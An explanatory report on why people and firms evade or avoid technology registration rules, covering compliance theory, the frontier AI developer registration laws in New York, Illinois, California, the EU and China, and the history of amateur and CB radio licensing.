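# Evasion and defiance of technology registration regimes, and what they predict for AI rules

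## Registration, licensing and the ways people avoid them

Technology registration requires people or companies to declare to a government that they own, make or operate a particular kind of device, software or system, and the government keeps an official list. Governments have required registration, or licensing, which is stricter because it requires permission, for radio transmitters, firearms, encryption software, drones and, more recently, AI models. Compliance has varied enormously. Some lists were nearly complete, but in other cases owners ignored the requirement or fought it in court, and companies redesigned their products to escape it or moved the work to another country. Economists, psychologists and criminologists have studied for decades why people obey such rules, mostly by looking at taxes, traffic and street crime, and much of what they found also applies to registration.

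People often confuse three duties that give the authority different powers. *Notification* means telling an authority that one has or does something. The authority can ask questions and punish people who fail to notify it or who lie, but it cannot decide whether the activity goes ahead. *Registration* means entering a person, company or object on an official list, usually as a condition of lawful possession or operation. Officials can prosecute someone who operates without registering, but they normally have to accept anyone who files. *Licensing* requires permission, which the authority can refuse, make conditional or withdraw.

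In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Milton Friedman (1962) distinguished registration from licensing by whether the state can refuse an applicant. Under registration, the state may charge a fee but must accept anyone willing to list his name. Between the two he put certification, under which the state vouches for a person's skill but still lets the uncertified practise. The names of actual laws are a poor guide to which kind they are. The Austrian television licence fee, described in *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field* (Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler, 2013), is registration in Friedman's sense, because a household files a form and pays, and no official decides whether it may have a television. Conversely, a register works as a licence if officials can remove people from it at their discretion.

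### What registers are for

The oldest use of registration is tracing people. In Friedman's example, a passenger robbed by a taxi driver at night need only remember the cab's number for the driver to be traced. Friedman gives a similar reason for registering shops that sell firearms, since after an act of violence the police want to know who had access to a weapon. Governments also use registers for taxation, listing either the people who owe a tax or those who collect it, such as shopkeepers who charge sales tax.

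*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which proposes national lists of advanced AI models, describes other purposes that registers serve in older industries. A company that registers must name an agent to accept legal papers, so that anyone suing it knows where to send them. American food plants give the Food and Drug Administration their address and contact details so that the agency can reach them. The European Union requires chemical suppliers to register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year, with safety data, and so learns what is on the market and in what quantity. A register can also help a legislature target a later law, because it shows who holds what. That last use is the one registrants fear, and the calculation below treats it separately.

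### Evasion, defiance, avoidance and relocation

Suppose a country requires owners to register any 3D printer that can make an object larger than twenty litres. People who do not want to be on the list have four options.

*Evasion* is breaking the rule while trying to go unnoticed. An owner might hide an unregistered printer in his cellar. *Defiance* is breaking or challenging the rule openly because one rejects it. Another owner might post a film of her unregistered printer at work and dare the ministry to prosecute. *Avoidance* is lawfully arranging one's affairs so that the rule does not apply, as when a manufacturer releases a nineteen-litre printer because only larger ones must be registered. *Relocation* is moving the activity to a place the rule does not reach. A workshop might ship its machines across the border and send the finished parts back to its customers.

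The right remedy depends on which of these is happening. More inspectors may find the printer in the cellar, but they can do nothing about the nineteen-litre model, because it is legal. The woman with the film would probably welcome them. A low number of registrations can result from any mix of the four, along with ignorance of the rule.

### A decision rule

A simple inequality helps to keep the motives apart. A person registers when

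B + pF ≥ C + qL

where

- B is the benefit of being on the register, such as cheaper insurance or access to a market;
- p is the chance that the authority catches an unregistered owner;
- F is the penalty if it does;
- C is the cost of registering, including fees, time and trouble;
- q is the chance that someone later uses the entry against the registrant;
- L is the loss if that happens, for instance through confiscation, a new tax or the leak of a trade secret.

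The inequality follows from comparing the two choices. Someone who registers gains B, pays C and carries an expected loss of qL. Someone who stays off the list carries an expected penalty of pF. Registering is at least as good when B − C − qL ≥ −pF, and rearranging the terms gives the rule. The rule applies the economist Gary Becker's account of crime in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), in which a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. In this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs.

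Suppose the owner of one of the large printers would get a small insurance discount for registering it, so B is 10 (in any currency). The fee and an hour of form-filling come to 40. She thinks there is a 5% chance that a later government will ban the machines and use the list to collect them, and hers is worth 600, so qL is 30. The fine for not registering is 500, but nobody inspects private houses and she puts her chance of getting caught at one in a thousand, so pF is 0.50. The left side of the inequality is 10.50 and the right side is 70, so she does not register.

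Parliament responds to the low numbers by raising the fine tenfold to 5,000. Her expected penalty rises to 5 and the left side to 15, but she still does not register. With detection this unlikely, the fine would have to reach 60,000 to change her decision, and few courts would impose that on someone for not filling in a form. The old fine of 500 would have been enough if p had been 12%. Changing other terms can also lead her to register. If shops had to refuse printing material to anyone without a registration number, and she valued a year's supply at 100, she would register without any increase in the fine. A seller, supplier or customer with such a duty is a *gatekeeper*.

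Under the rule, doubling p has the same effect as doubling F, but people do not seem to respond to the two equally. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that a change in the probability of conviction affects offending more than a change in the punishment, and remarked that no prominent theory explained it. The psychologist Tom Tyler (2024), reviewing later research on deterrence, likewise ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. In these studies, deterrence depends on the perceived risk, which may be far from the true risk.

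The terms q and L are central to registration, though they are less familiar from the study of crime, where people don't volunteer to be listed. Friedman thought that registration tends to be the first step towards certification and licensing, partly because established members of a trade press for each extension to keep out competitors. McKernon and colleagues insist that their AI register is no "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and they recommend keeping it separate from any licence. They also list what it could later make possible, including licensing, restricted access to the most powerful models and mandatory off-switches. Even if both statements are sincere, a developer deciding whether to file will treat the list of later uses as an estimate of L. Promises by today's officials cannot fix q, because a later legislature can change the law. McKernon and colleagues name the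 wish to avoid further regulation as one reason developers would have not to report.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people mind the consequences of being on a list more than the listing itself. In Malawi, Campos, Goldstein and McKenzie offered informal firms help obtaining either a business registration certificate that carried no tax obligation or business and tax registration together. Demand for the certificate was extremely high, but very few firms registered for tax. The result is suggestive for q and L but does not isolate them. Tax registration leads almost automatically to tax, so the firms were reacting to a known cost rather than to a suspicion about what the state might do later.

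The inequality also simplifies by putting everything in money and assuming a person indifferent to risk itself. It counts only the penalty for getting caught, but an owner who is caught usually ends up on the register too, with the consequences of being registered. Austrian inspectors who find an unregistered television enrol the household and typically collect the fee for several past months.

### What the rule leaves out

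Calculations about the risk of punishment explain only part of what people do. Tyler's review concludes that deterrence often reduces crime, but that the effect is usually weak. In one study of drug laws that he cites, by Robert MacCoun, differences in how people estimated the risk accounted for about five percent of the variance.

Ignorance is the most obvious omission, since an owner who has never heard of the duty to register cannot weigh the costs and benefits of complying. It is also surprisingly hard to measure. The best evidence comes from a 2005 field experiment on the Austrian television fee, which Fellner and colleagues ran with more than 50,000 people whom the collecting agency had identified as potential evaders. The fee ran from €206 to €263 a year and the maximum fine was €2,180. A household that considered only money and expected the full fine would therefore have had reason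 to pay only if it thought its chance of detection was at least roughly 9 to 12%, depending on the fee. The agency sent letters to a random 95% of the group. Within 50 days, 7.7% of the recipients had registered, compared with 0.8% of those who got no letter.

That is a large effect for a letter, and ignorance or forgetfulness may explain some of it. But the letter also came with a form and a postage-paid envelope, which lowered C, and it told people that the agency was watching them, which raised their perceived p. Fellner and colleagues could not separate these explanations, though their accompanying survey showed that such letters raise the perceived risk of detection. Some recipients got a version that stressed the likelihood of an inspection, which added about one percentage point to the registration rate even though enforcement was the same for everyone.

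The experiment also tested two motives that the inequality leaves out. One version of the mailing appealed to fairness, and another told recipients that 94% of Austrians paid. Neither raised registrations overall. The 94% figure had a weak positive effect in municipalities where people believed evasion was common and a weak negative effect where they believed it was rare, as one would expect if people are influenced by what they think others do. The failure of the fairness appeal is weak evidence about the wider population, because the recipients were suspected evaders, the people least likely to respond to it.

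The classic source for the view that moral commitments do matter is Tyler's 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*. Its central concept is *legitimacy*, the quality that makes people feel obliged to obey an authority or a law. Tyler interviewed 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. He found that personal morality and the belief that the law was legitimate were the main influences on whether people complied, ahead of self-interest. Legitimacy depended heavily on *procedural justice*, which is whether people thought the authorities followed fair procedures and, in particular, gave them a chance to put their own case. People who thought the procedures were fair could accept a decision that went against them.

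The sociologist V. Lee Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, thought this a serious challenge to the view that people obey out of self-interest, but she cautioned that several causal models might fit the same interview data and that the findings from the repeat interviews most needed replication. She also suspected that the theory might hold only in stable and reasonably prosperous democracies. Nagin and Telep, in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed newer studies and still found no good evidence that fairer treatment by the police causes people to obey the law more. People who think well of the police also report obeying the law, but that association could arise in other ways.

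Legitimacy is likely to be a particular problem for registers. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, observe that it becomes more contested when a law restricts behaviour that people do not regard as wrong in itself. Few people think murder is acceptable, and nobody gains much by driving on the wrong side of the road, but owning a printer without telling the ministry harms no one visibly, and the owner may sincerely see nothing to be ashamed of. Tyler and Mentovich add that coercion fails where the state cannot monitor a widespread activity, that community norms can sustain compliance when trust in law is low, and that threats can crowd out people's existing willingness to comply. If that last point is right, B, p and F are not independent of the motives the inequality omits, and an authority that raises F sharply may lose people who would have registered anyway.

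A stronger version of this worry is the defiance theory that the criminologist Lawrence Sherman set out in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (1993). Punishment may reduce later offending, increase it or make no difference. Sherman argued that it increases offending when the offender sees the sanction as unfair and as a stigma on himself instead of on the act, has weak ties to the authority or the community it represents, and refuses to acknowledge the shame. Groups can react this way too. The same sanction may also make onlookers more obedient and the person punished less so. Sherman's "defiance" means more offending after punishment, so it includes a man who responds by hiding his printer more carefully, whom this report would call an evader. Researchers disagree about how often the conditions hold. John Braithwaite (2018), also a criminologist, argues that defiance outweighs deterrence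 under most circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with Tyler's reading that deterrence works on the whole, but weakly. Both men are writing mainly about crime, and the theory is of little help in understanding people whom the authority has never found.

Most of this research concerns individuals. The standard work on companies is *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), which argues that regulators and scholars had wasted years debating whether firms respond to punishment or to persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite saw firms as bundles of contradictory commitments. They held that some obey only when it is profitable, and most obey most of the time because it is the law. Braithwaite had watched nursing homes agree to expensive changes in places where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Managers explained that the law required the changes or that the inspector was right about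 the residents. These homes complied even though p in the inequality was close to zero. Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that executives who talked about responsibility often acted irresponsibly.

Their remedy is an *enforcement pyramid*. The regulator begins with persuasion, escalates to warnings and penalties when a firm cheats, and returns to persuasion when the firm complies again. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma and shown that this tit-for-tat pattern can make cooperation rational for both sides. Starting with punishment wastes money on litigation and encourages an organised business culture of resistance, in which firms hunt for loopholes and the state writes ever more specific rules to close them. This theory of why firms avoid rules applies to any register with a numerical threshold.

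Tests of the approach have given mixed results. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, measured how businesses experienced an enforcement agency and found little tit-for-tat in practice. Where it did occur, they found a small amount of evidence that it changed behaviour and none that it changed attitudes. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) reviews 24 cases. Responsive methods did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six, and the other ten were mixed or unclear. Half of the favourable results were reported without numbers. According to the review, the method should work better when regulator and firm deal with each other repeatedly. This matters for registers, because a chemicals company has repeated dealings with its regulator but a household that files one form does not, which leaves the regulator few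 chances to move up the pyramid.

### Why compliance rates mislead

Any claim about which of these forces prevailed in a given case rests on a *compliance rate*, the number of things registered divided by the number that should be. The authority can usually get the first number from its own database, but nobody knows the second, because the register is often the only attempt at a count.

Suppose that the owners of 60,000 large printers have registered them in the first year of a registration law. The manufacturers' association, which opposed the law, announces that its members have sold 600,000 such printers over the years, so compliance is only 10%. The ministry that runs the register has estimated from a household survey that 100,000 large printers are in working order, so it announces 60% compliance and calls the year a success. Both figures are defensible, and each party has chosen the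 one that suits it. The association's total includes printers that owners have scrapped, sold abroad or left broken, while the survey will have missed owners who concealed their printers from the interviewers as well as from the ministry.

The first question to ask about a published registration rate, especially for guns, is who supplied the denominator and what they wanted to prove. The numerator also needs checking, because a register fills up with dead owners and discarded machines if nobody removes old entries. A register that lists people will also give a different rate from one that lists objects if many people own several.

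Some registration regimes have a reliable count of who should register. In July 2005, 94% of Austrian households were registered for the television fee, and only about one percent owned neither a television nor a radio, which puts compliance at around 95%. Fellner and colleagues could treat that as a reasonable approximation because Austria keeps residence records for other purposes, and almost every household in them owes the fee. There is no comparable list of people who own printers, drones or guns.

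Even when the compliance rate is unknowable, a change in it can be informative. If shops start asking for a registration number and registrations rise from 60,000 to 90,000 within a few months, the association's estimate of compliance rises from 10 to 15% and the ministry's from 60 to 90%. They will still disagree about the rate, but by both estimates compliance has risen by half, provided that the total number of printers in the country has not changed much in that time.

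## What AI registration rules ask of developers

AI registration laws cover only a few companies, most of them well known, whereas nobody knows how many drones or guns a country contains. New York and Illinois will both start requiring these companies to register on 1 January 2027. California requires the same companies to publish safety documents but keeps no register. The European Union requires developers to notify it of each very large model, and China requires filings that, for chatbots, come close to a licence.

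### New York's disclosure statement

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. This rule is section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, and the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives the full text. It is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

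A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after the original training run. A cluster of 30,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 96 days to reach 10^26. A *large frontier developer* is one that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Both definitions come from the amending bill, which the New York State Senate also publishes.

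Because the definition includes companies that have only begun training, a company can have to file a disclosure statement months before it has a finished model. It can also have to file one for a model it never sells, since developing or operating a model in New York counts as well as offering it to customers. A start-up with a huge model and little revenue does not have to file, but it must still publish a basic report on each model it releases. A small laboratory that belongs to a large technology company must file, because its parent's revenue counts. The act exempts New York's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium.

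Developers file with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's banks and insurers. In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that DIGIT's deputy director would be its first full-time employee. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and developers have until 1 January to register.

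The statement must give every name under which the company does business, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for answering official inquiries. A privately held company must also list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is whoever actually benefits from the holding. A publicly traded company must list only holders of 50% or more, and many have none.

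A developer could supply every item the statute lists without describing its models, naming them, or saying how much computation went into them. DIGIT can ask for more, because the act lets it prescribe the form and require further information. Otherwise, officials learn about the models through the act's other duties. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage *catastrophic risk*, which roughly means the risk that a model contributes to a single incident with more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Every three months, they must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of that risk from their internal use of their models. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

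A disclosure statement lasts two years. The developer must renew it sooner if the model's ownership or any of the disclosed information changes materially, so a private company that takes on a new 5% investor will probably have to file again.

DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed. It has to leave out only the contacts, and it is unclear whether it will publish the owners. The act exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments, but not disclosure statements, from the state's freedom of information law. A journalist or a competitor could therefore request a disclosure statement, and the company would have to rely on that law's general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets. For a closely held company, the names of its investors may well be the most sensitive part of the filing.

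### The cost of staying off New York's list

After notice and a hearing, DIGIT may impose a civil penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file, or that files false information and does not correct it. Over a full year, the penalty comes to $365,000. That is about 0.07% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to register, which has revenue of just over $500 million, and less than 0.004% for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

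DIGIT can also collect the developer's share of the scheme's cost, so a developer that stays off the list still owes the fee, which could easily be the larger sum. The act calls for pro rata shares but does not specify how to calculate them. If the scheme cost $10 million a year and ten companies split it equally, each would owe $1 million. Registered companies therefore have a small reason to report an unregistered rival, because its absence raises their own shares.

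The attorney general can seek larger penalties in court, up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and up to $3 million for each later one. These apply to a large frontier developer that fails to "publish or transmit" a document the act requires, which Wiley reads as including the disclosure statement. Section 1428 favours that reading because it makes the daily penalty additional to any other penalty under the act, though a defendant might argue that the section refers to "filing" rather than publishing or transmitting. If Wiley is right, and a year without filing counts as a single first violation, the maximum rises to $1.365 million plus the unpaid fee, or about 0.27% of revenue for the smallest company covered. A court might instead treat a long refusal as several violations.

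The most serious threat to an unregistered developer may be a court order under a much older New York statute, section 63(12) of the Executive Law. Section 1428 of the RAISE Act makes it unlawful to operate without a disclosure statement, but the act gives DIGIT no power to order a company to stop. Section 63(12) lets the attorney general ask a court to halt business activity that involves repeated or persistent illegality, and the RAISE Act leaves remedies under other laws intact. An order to stop serving New York customers would cost a developer far more than $1,000 a day. No court has considered whether a missing statement would justify one. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and she was still hiring its staff, EconoTimes reported.

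For a well-known developer, the chance of detection (p in the inequality above) is close to one, because anyone can compare a short public list with the companies whose products they use. The penalty is small, but so is the cost of filing, since the company owes the fee either way. That leaves qL, the fear of later use. DIGIT can add reporting requirements by regulation, without a legislative vote, and from 2028 it must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the act. A developer might reasonably expect the duties to grow, but they would apply whether or not it had registered, so refusing to file would protect it only if officials did not know it existed. Gun owners who refuse to register are in a different position, since the state may have no other record of what they own.

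### Illinois and California

Illinois has adopted much the same scheme in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on 7 July, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Latham & Watkins piece also compares the act with its predecessors in New York and California, and the thresholds are the same in all three states.

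From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. As in New York, the statement covers identity, addresses, ownership and contacts, but developers must renew it every year instead of every two. The agency will also charge developers pro rata fees. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

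Illinois goes further than New York by requiring an annual audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience with technical experts in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make payment depend on the result. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send a redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. Since the auditor checks compliance with the whole act, an audit should reveal a late or inaccurate disclosure statement. It will do little about a developer that ignores the act, because that developer will not hire an auditor. The act also reserves AI regulation to the state, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)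 explains, so Chicago cannot start its own register.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million. The act has no disclosure statement and no register. Officials can compile a list of developers from what companies publish, but no official record would show that a company that published nothing is missing.

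### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the test for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets the test once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American figure, and the cluster described above would pass it in under ten days. The duty has applied since August 2025 and has no revenue threshold.

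The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the duty can arise before training ends. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects this argument, the model keeps its classification. The Commission can also classify a model that nobody has reported, including one below the threshold. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. The rules cover foreign companies that put their models on the EU market, and those companies must appoint a representative in the Union.

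The penalties are much larger than New York's. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, more than 800 times a full year of New York's daily penalties. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers do not need its permission before releasing one.

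China's rules apply based on a service's influence over the public rather than a computing threshold. Since March 2022, providers of algorithmic recommendation services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The filing gives the provider's name, the type of algorithm, its field of use and a security self-assessment. The regulator has 30 working days to accept a complete filing and issue a number, which the provider must display. It also publishes lists of the algorithms on file. A provider that refuses to correct a violation risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or roughly $14,000 at most. Officials can also order it to suspend updates, which is likely to worry a large company more than the fine.

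Chatbots and other generative services face a heavier procedure. Measures in force since August 2023 require a security assessment as well as a filing if such a service is open to the Chinese public and could influence opinion. In practice, officials examine and test the service before it launches, and a provider that doesn't satisfy them must make changes and try again. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, gives an idea of what they look for. Developers were to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. Unacceptable answers included political content that the state forbids. The measures don't cover a company that trains a model for internal use and never offers it to the public in China, however large the model is.

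### Federal orders and bills

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that created a national reporting duty in the United States. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies that were training models with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the Department of Commerce about the training, who held the finished models, how they were protected, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He could end the duty without Congress because no statute specifically required the reports.

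New York and Illinois have put developers' duties into statutes, which only their legislatures can repeal, but a federal challenge could still block them. Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and announced a task force to sue states whose AI laws conflict with it. A White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of state laws would undermine American innovation. An executive order cannot strike down a state law, so the administration would need to win in court or persuade Congress to act. An order in June 2026 set up a government review of new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins note that the review is voluntary. New York lets DIGIT accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard only for incident reporting, so a developer that took this route would still have to register.

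Congress has passed no law requiring AI developers to register. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a 2026 House bill, and a Senate text from the same year is a draft. In summer 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a separate bill that would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois filing duties begin, and any bill that has not become law by then must be reintroduced in the next Congress.

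### Proposals to register models

Proposals for an AI register predate the state laws. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for one in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argued that governments could hardly decide how to regulate large models without knowing which ones existed and who was building them. McKernon and colleagues developed the idea in a 2024 proposal designed to burden developers as little as possible. Developers would report each advanced model's architecture and size, and the computation and data used to build it. The main sanction would be a court order, backed by a rule that customers use only registered models. Fines would be secondary, which makes sense because a large developer could pay New York's fine of $1,000 a day indefinitely.

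Both proposals would register models, whereas the New York and Illinois laws register companies. A register of companies is easy to keep up to date and contains little that a competitor could use, apart from the names of investors. But it gives officials little information. New York could have a complete and accurate list on 2 January and still not know that one of the companies was halfway through training a model ten times larger than its last. A register of models would include this, but the developer would have more to lose from a leak, which makes L larger. The developer would also have to file much more often, and someone would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The EU has accepted some of these difficulties by requiring notification for each model.

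### From notification to licensing

New York's "disclosure statement" is a registration, and a Chinese "filing" can work as a licence. The table below classifies each duty by what happens if a developer does not file and whether officials can reject the filing.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | When the developer files | Can officials refuse? | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's transparency act | In force since January 2026 | No filing to join a list; incidents within 15 days | No | Publication, with notification of incidents |
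| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | During or before training | No | Notification |
| EU AI Act, models above 10^25 operations | In force since August 2025 | Within two weeks | No, but they can restrict or withdraw a model later | Notification |
| New York, section 1428 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Before operating; every two years | No | Registration |
| Illinois disclosure statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Every year | No | Registration |
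| Carnegie and McKernon registries | Proposals only | For each large model | No | Registration |
| China, recommendation algorithms | In force since March 2022 | Within ten working days of launch | Only if the filing is incomplete | Registration |
| China, public generative services | In force since August 2023 | Before launch, in practice | Yes, in practice | Licensing in effect |

The EU duty is the hardest to classify. It is a notification duty, because a developer that has notified the Commission can release its model without waiting for an answer. But the Commission can also withdraw a model, as most licensing authorities can, and a developer thinking about qL would probably consider this power when deciding how prominently to sell in Europe.

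New York's rule could also move toward licensing without a change in the statute. Section 1428 gives DIGIT no grounds for rejecting a developer, so the rule is registration in Friedman's sense. But DIGIT decides what the form must contain, and a developer whose statement is incomplete may not lawfully operate. If the office began asking for detailed evidence about a model's safety and treated weak evidence as an incomplete answer, developers would in effect need its approval. They would have a good case that this went beyond the act, which lets DIGIT add reporting requirements but has no provision for requiring permission.

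## Detection: amateur and citizens band radio

New York and Illinois will register a small number of companies that officials could name in advance. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, has tried to license both people it could easily identify and people it could not. Amateur radio operators, or hams, must pass an examination before they transmit, and as far as anyone can tell most have done so. Users of citizens band (CB) radio only had to send in a form, but a large and unknown number never did, and the FCC stopped licensing them in 1983. The equipment was similar, and the CB channels came from a band that amateurs had used, so technology explains little of the difference in compliance.

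### Amateur licensing since 1912

Before 1912 anyone in the United States could build and use a radio transmitter. The Navy complained for years that amateurs were drowning out its messages. The Radio Act of 1912, which Congress passed four months after the *Titanic* sank, required a licence for the station and another for its operator. It restricted amateurs to one kilowatt of power and to wavelengths of 200 metres or less, which engineers then thought nearly worthless. Anyone who transmitted without a licence risked a fine of up to $500 and the loss of their equipment. People who only listened did not need a licence.

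Applicants for an operator's licence took a test in Morse code, the workings of their equipment and the law. Each station received a call sign, which the operator had to send on the air, and the Department of Commerce published the call signs with names and addresses. In 1923 a federal appeals court held that the Secretary of Commerce could not refuse a station licence to an applicant who met the act's conditions, so the licence was a registration in Friedman's sense. Congress gave officials real discretion over station licences in 1927.

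The government closed the whole service twice. It ordered amateurs off the air in April 1917, when the country entered the First World War, and kept them off until the autumn of 1919. The FCC shut them down again after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and began to readmit them in November 1945. This is the danger gun owners see in being on a list, yet amateurs took out licences again after both wars. The bans were temporary and covered unlicensed stations too, so staying off the list would only have given an amateur a better chance of breaking the ban unnoticed.

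By most accounts, many amateurs ignored the 1912 act at first because the Commerce Department had only a few inspectors for the whole country. The number who did so is guesswork, and there is no reliable compliance rate for later decades either, but unlicensed operation on the amateur bands continued. The ARRL, the American amateurs' national association, agreed with the FCC that there had been many recent cases of unlicensed people using CB sets that had been modified or built to work on amateur frequencies.

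Amateurs do much of the detecting themselves. An operator can look up an unfamiliar call sign, and knows that something is wrong if a transmission has none. For most of the ARRL's history, its volunteer observers listened to the bands and wrote to operators whose signals broke the rules, usually before any official became involved. Many hams own direction-finding equipment and enjoy using it. The FCC has thousands of unpaid monitors with a personal interest in keeping intruders out.

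The licence is also worth having. It allows much more power than CB and a wide choice of frequencies, some of which carry a signal around the world, and it lets the holder build and alter equipment. Above all, it gives access to other amateurs, who are not supposed to talk to unlicensed stations, so someone without a call sign would have few people to talk to.

### A licence for everyone

The FCC created a citizens radio service in 1945, but suitable equipment was expensive, and by 1958 it had issued only about 40,000 licences. That year it opened a new class, which became known as CB, on frequencies where cheap sets would work. *Actions Taken or Needed to Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), an audit by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), covers CB's history to 1975. The FCC meant CB for short business and necessary personal messages. Applicants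 did not have to pass an examination or show a need, and in 1975 an FCC examiner spent about two minutes on each application, so the CB licence too was really a registration.

People soon used CB to chat. A 1960s article in Time reported more than 350,000 licensed users and 10,000 applications a month, and called the service a huge pain for the FCC. The real boom followed the oil embargo of 1973–74 and the national 55 mph speed limit. Truckers used CB to warn one another about police radar, films and songs glamorized the truckers, and ordinary motorists bought sets to join in.

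Monthly licence applications show how fast this happened. The figures up to March 1976 come from Bradley (1976), in *Citizens Band Radio Digest*. The 1977 figure comes from the FCC's *Request for Authority to Dispose of Records* (1977), in which the agency asked to discard old application forms that filled about 7,800 cubic feet of federal storage.

| Month | Applications | Source |
|---|---|---|
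| January 1973 | 23,000 | Bradley |
| January 1974 | 32,000 | Bradley |
| February 1975 | 62,000 | Bradley |
| March 1975 | 146,000 | Bradley |
| January 1976 | 513,000 | Bradley |
| March 1976 | 561,000 | Bradley |
| 1977, monthly rate | 1,000,000 | FCC |

Annual totals are less reliable. In the Detroit News' *C B Radio* (1976), an FCC commissioner wrote that the agency had issued 38,611 licences in 1958 and had added 1,530,824 new licensees in 1975. Both numbers are close to GAO's figures for all licences issued by 1958 and all those in force in June 1975. The commissioner may have mistaken running totals for annual ones, although the application figures make 1.5 million new licences in 1975 quite possible.

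Early in 1975 the FCC cut the fee for a five-year licence from $20 to $4. Applications more than doubled between February and March, which suggests that the fee mattered even though the cut saved only $3.20 a year. But applications had dipped in February, probably because some people were waiting for the lower fee, and the CB craze was growing anyway. It is also impossible to tell how many of the March applicants had already been on the air without a licence and how many had just bought a set.

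Applicants in 1976 also waited months for a licence while they had working radios in their cars, and the commissioner admitted that many had started transmitting illegally. The FCC responded with a temporary permit that let buyers transmit as soon as they had posted their application. That June, manufacturers and user groups told the White House that the permit had ended the frustration.

### "Virtually unenforceable"

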